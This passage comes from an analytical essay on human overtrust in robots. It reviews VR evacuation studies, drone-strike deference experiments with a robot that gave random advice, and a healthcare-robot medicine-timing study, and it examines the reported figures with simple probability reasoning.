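The 2023 paper gives no figures for how many people followed the robot. Holbrook and colleagues write only that participants took the simulated shooting seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier experiments in real buildings.

UC Merced's *How I AI*, an interview with Holbrook, describes a study in which over half of the participants delayed evacuating because the robot told them to stay. It also reports that people were significantly more likely to follow humanoid robots than mechanical-looking ones. The interview gives no sample sizes and doesn't specify whether the people who delayed were facing a fire or a shooting. Staying in a building that is filling with smoke is usually a mistake, but hiding from a gunman can be sensible, so the figure for delayed evacuations means little without the share of people who stayed when the robot gave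 no advice.

By late 2026, the researchers had apparently not published how many people followed each robot in the simulated shooting, how many used the nearby exits when the robot powered down, or where people looked before they decided. In 2023, Holbrook and colleagues described their analysis as exploratory and planned to preregister a replication of any promising findings. Wagner's group has published a school-shooting study, but in it McClurg and Wagner had 150 university participants play the shooter, to see whether robots could distract and impede them.

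There is better evidence on whether people in VR behave as they would in a building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* reports a preregistered VR replication of an evacuation experiment first run in a real building. In both versions, participants followed a robot to a place where they read an article. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot tried to guide them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of closer, familiar ones. People's choice of exit, the time they took and their trust in the robot were similar in the two settings.

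This result may help explain why the smoke experiment and the computer simulations differed. Ullrich and colleagues suggested that feeling real danger may make people more trusting of a faulty robot. But people wearing a headset know there is no fire, and they still treated the robot much as people in the building did. Actual danger may therefore matter less than other things VR shares with a building, such as a robot that seems to be in the room. However, the alarm in the building may not have frightened people much either, and the replication didn't test a robot that had failed.

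People don't follow every robot they meet in VR. In *Red or blue door*, a study from the University of Twente, 75 people searched a virtual maze with an autonomous drone in a military scenario. The researchers wanted to compare what happens when a drone fails people by mistake and by choice, but compliance was so low that they dropped their planned analyses. Participants chose in room after room whether to take the drone's advice, which would have made it obvious, as in the Georgia Tech mazes, that they could do without that advice.

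### Twelve targets and a robot that guessed

Holbrook and Wagner have published full results for a different task, in which a robot advises people during a simulated drone war. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with this task.

In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for about two-thirds of a second. A tick on a photograph meant enemies were inside, and a tilde meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage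 from a drone strike.

The robot told participants that it could process such images, that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it could not process the images. It disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, regardless of whether they were right.

The first experiment involved 135 students. About half had a life-sized humanoid robot in the room, and the others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The second experiment took place online.

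| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, people also reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second.

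UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a news release about the experiments, reports that accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. That fall applies only to the rounds in which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people nearly always kept their answer, so their accuracy hardly changed. Across all 12 rounds, roughly 63% of final answers were right in the first experiment and roughly 53% in the second.

People were selective about which answers they changed. The figures from the first experiment imply that, when the robot disagreed, they gave up about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 62% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones, yet Holbrook and colleagues report that people gave up wrong answers more readily. Either first answers were unusually accurate in the rounds where the robot disagreed, or one of the published percentages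 is off, so the 41.3% figure needs some caution. The finding that people changed their answers about two-thirds of the time doesn't depend on that figure.

### Doubting oneself or believing the robot

People may have changed their answers because they thought the robot was good at the task. They may also have trusted their own memory so little that they welcomed anything that settled the matter. Simple probability helps to distinguish these explanations.

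Let c be the chance, in the participant's own estimation, that their first answer is right, and q the chance that the robot is right. There are only two possible answers, so when the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that it is the participant is

c(1 − q) / [c(1 − q) + q(1 − c)]

When the robot disagrees, the chance that a participant's own answer is right falls below one half whenever the robot's accuracy (q) is greater than the participant's confidence (c). A participant who is 60% sure and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time should now think their own answer has only a 27% chance of being right, and should change it. Someone who is merely guessing (c = 0.5) should change their answer for any robot they think is better than a coin toss. So a person can sensibly defer to a robot they don't rate highly if they are unsure enough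 of their own answer.

People in the drone experiments were more likely to defer to the robot when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, those who changed their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 49 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. The second experiment produced almost the same figures. The researchers had adjusted the task's difficulty to keep people unsure, so the high rate of deference partly reflects that difficulty.

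But uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points. Someone who thought the robot was guessing would have had no reason to feel surer when it agreed. So people must have thought its answer carried some information, or at least found its agreement reassuring.

The ratings are more direct evidence that people thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85, on a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). People who rated the robot further above themselves were more likely to change their answers when it disagreed. In both experiments, people who thought the robot was more intelligent were also more likely to defer to it.

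Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people deferred at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just because they were obeying an authority. I think the first claim is well supported, but the second is harder to establish from these data because people who defer to an authority may also assume that it is intelligent. Participants also gave the ratings after all 12 rounds, when those who had repeatedly sided with the robot had a motive to think well of it.

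A human adviser would have been a useful comparison. If people changed their answers just as often when another student disagreed with them, there would be little reason to attribute the result to the adviser being a robot. Another useful comparison would be to let people answer again without any advice, because some would change their minds anyway.

Participants also had good reasons to trust the robot. It turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, and it agreed with every participant in the practice round. A working computer with a camera should be better than a person at remembering which of eight symbols appeared on which photograph. The belief was false only because the researchers had made it so. This still counts as overtrust by the narrow definition, but it was a much more reasonable mistake than expecting good directions from a guide that has just got lost.

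### A robot nobody saw fail

The robot in the drone experiments was useless, but participants could not check this. The researchers never told them which answers were right, so nobody saw the robot make a mistake.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred from the frequent disagreements that something was wrong with it. That would have been difficult. Take someone who gets 72% of the answers right, working with a robot that gets 90% right. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in

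0.72 × 0.1 + 0.28 × 0.9 ≈ 32%

of rounds, or about four out of 12. Six or more disagreements would still happen about 16% of the time. Participants who thought they were doing badly would have expected even more disagreements, and could easily have taken six of them as a sign of their own poor memory.

The experiments therefore show how people respond to advice of unknown quality. They can't show whether people would keep deferring to a robot after seeing it fail, but the task would be a good way to test this if researchers told half of the participants after each round whether the robot had been right. Without that feedback, people changed their answers in 58% to 67% of disagreements. Unlike the result of the smoke experiment, that figure has plenty of room to fall.

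People also considered what would happen if the robot was wrong. They were less likely to change their answer when siding with the robot meant killing people they had just judged to be civilians. Guests in the Robot House were likewise more careful about requests with effects they could not undo. The robot was presumably just as knowledgeable in either case, so people's decisions depended on more than their belief in its knowledge.

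The robot's body made little difference. People in the first experiment deferred about equally to the robot in the room and the robot on the screen, unlike the people in the textbook experiment. In the second, they changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9% with a box that talked the same way, and 65.1% with a box that displayed its opinion as text. The talking robots had a small but statistically significant advantage over the silent one, and the humanoid's face and arms did not add to it.

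This seems to conflict with the report that people in VR emergencies are significantly more likely to follow a humanoid. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that trust depends on how well a robot's appearance suits its task. A box with cameras looks suited to classifying photographs, but people may expect a guide to have legs and a face. It's also possible that a humanoid's advantage in VR is just as small, since the full results haven't been published yet.

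### A disagreement about medicine

The drone experiments gave people little reason to suspect a malfunction. *Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025) gave its participants more. It showed 176 people a video of a household healthcare robot called Furhat, filmed from its user's point of view. The robot announces that it is 4 p.m. and time to take some medicine. The user remembers the time as 5 p.m. and questions the robot, which stands by what it said.

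Participants imagined being the user and decided what to do. Of the 176, 113 (64%) would take the medicine at the robot's time and 53 (30%) at the time the user remembered. The researchers then asked what had most likely caused the discrepancy. These are the four most common kinds of answer:

| Most likely cause | Would take the medicine at the robot's time |
|---|---|
| The user's own mistake | 55 of 63 (87%) |
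| A clock change | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| A problem with the robot | 16 of 35 (46%) |
| Somebody else changed the information | 12 of 35 (34%) |

The last two rows of the table show that many people followed the robot even when they suspected a malfunction or interference. Wang and colleagues regard this as a sign of overtrust, and it resembles the smoke experiment. But suspicion still mattered a great deal. People who blamed the robot were about half as likely to follow it as people who blamed the user, a difference far larger than chance would produce.

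People can also have sensible reasons to follow a robot they suspect of malfunctioning. Participants named the most likely cause, and someone who puts the chance of a malfunction at 40%, ahead of several other possibilities, can still think the robot's time is probably right. The category for problems with the robot also includes answers such as "settings were updated", which could mean that 4 p.m. was the correct new time. The stakes may have seemed low too. If taking the medicine an hour early does no harm, the loss L in the risk equation is small, and people can follow the robot even if they don't believe it.

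The order of the questions makes it hard to tell cause from effect. Participants chose a time before they explained the discrepancy, so they had a motive to justify their choice by blaming the user's memory if they had followed the robot, or the robot if they had rejected its advice. Suspicion might have turned out to matter less if the researchers had asked for the explanation first. A stronger test would give people the cause, for example by telling half of them that the robot's software had crashed that morning.

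The participants also had no memory of their own to feel sure about, only a stranger's statement that the time was 5 p.m. A person who has taken the same pill at five every day for a year would be much harder to persuade. In the earlier calculation, the video made c low and vague, and the participants needed only to think that an electronic schedule is usually more reliable than somebody's recollection. Many people would think the same of a paper calendar, but the study did not compare the robot with one.

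The number of people who followed the robot did not change significantly when it gave reasons. When it cited a record of someone editing the schedule from an iPad, participants more often suspected another person, but most still took its advice.

The trust questionnaire also did not distinguish people who followed the robot from those who did not. On a scale from 0 to 7, people who took the robot's advice rated its performance at 4.68 on average, and those who relied on the user's memory rated it at 4.25, not a significant difference. This is the reverse of the Hertfordshire result, because people made opposite decisions while reporting similar trust.

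### Better informed but not infallible

The drone and medicine experiments give some support to Wagner's remark, in the Georgia Tech Research Institute's 2016 press release, that people think robots know more than they really do. They give very little support to the idea that people think robots never make mistakes. On average, people rated the robot in the drone task a little below "good" and well short of "perfect". A fifth of the people who watched the medicine video thought a problem with the robot was the most likely cause of the disagreement. Most participants in both studies seem to have thought the robot could be wrong but that following it was still the better choice.

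The drone experiments also support Wagner's remark for only one kind of knowledge. Participants thought that a machine introduced as an image processor was better than they were at processing images, but this doesn't show that they thought it knew more about anything else. Holbrook said in UC Merced's news release that people see AI do extraordinary things in one domain and expect the same in another. That would explain why people trust a robot they have just met, but neither experiment tested the idea, because the robot had only one job.

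An evacuation robot would need a different kind of knowledge. People in the smoke experiment could have been sure where the front door was but unsure whether the smoky hallway leading to it was safe. They might have thought the robot had information about the fire that they lacked. The experiments with messages give this idea only mixed support. A robot's claim to know the closest exit persuaded some people, but details of how it knew did not make the message more persuasive.

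People may notice a robot's failure, lower their opinion of it and follow it anyway because they still think its route is more likely to be safe than their own. Suppose two people give the robot's route a 90% chance of being safe, then lower that to 60% after it gets lost. The one who gives their own route an 80% chance should stop following the robot, but the one who gives theirs a 50% chance should still follow it, even though both have lowered their opinion of it by the same amount.

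If this is right, a robot's failure should matter most to people who have an alternative they believe in. A direct test would show half of the participants, just before they choose, that the hallway to the front door is clear. The office simulation fits the prediction, because people there had a marked exit nearby and most abandoned the robot after its detour. The emergency maze is harder to explain, because nearly half of the participants gave up on a failed robot without knowing the way out. But they believed that about half of people survived without a robot, so anyone who now thought the robot had less than an even chance of getting them out had a reason to go alone.
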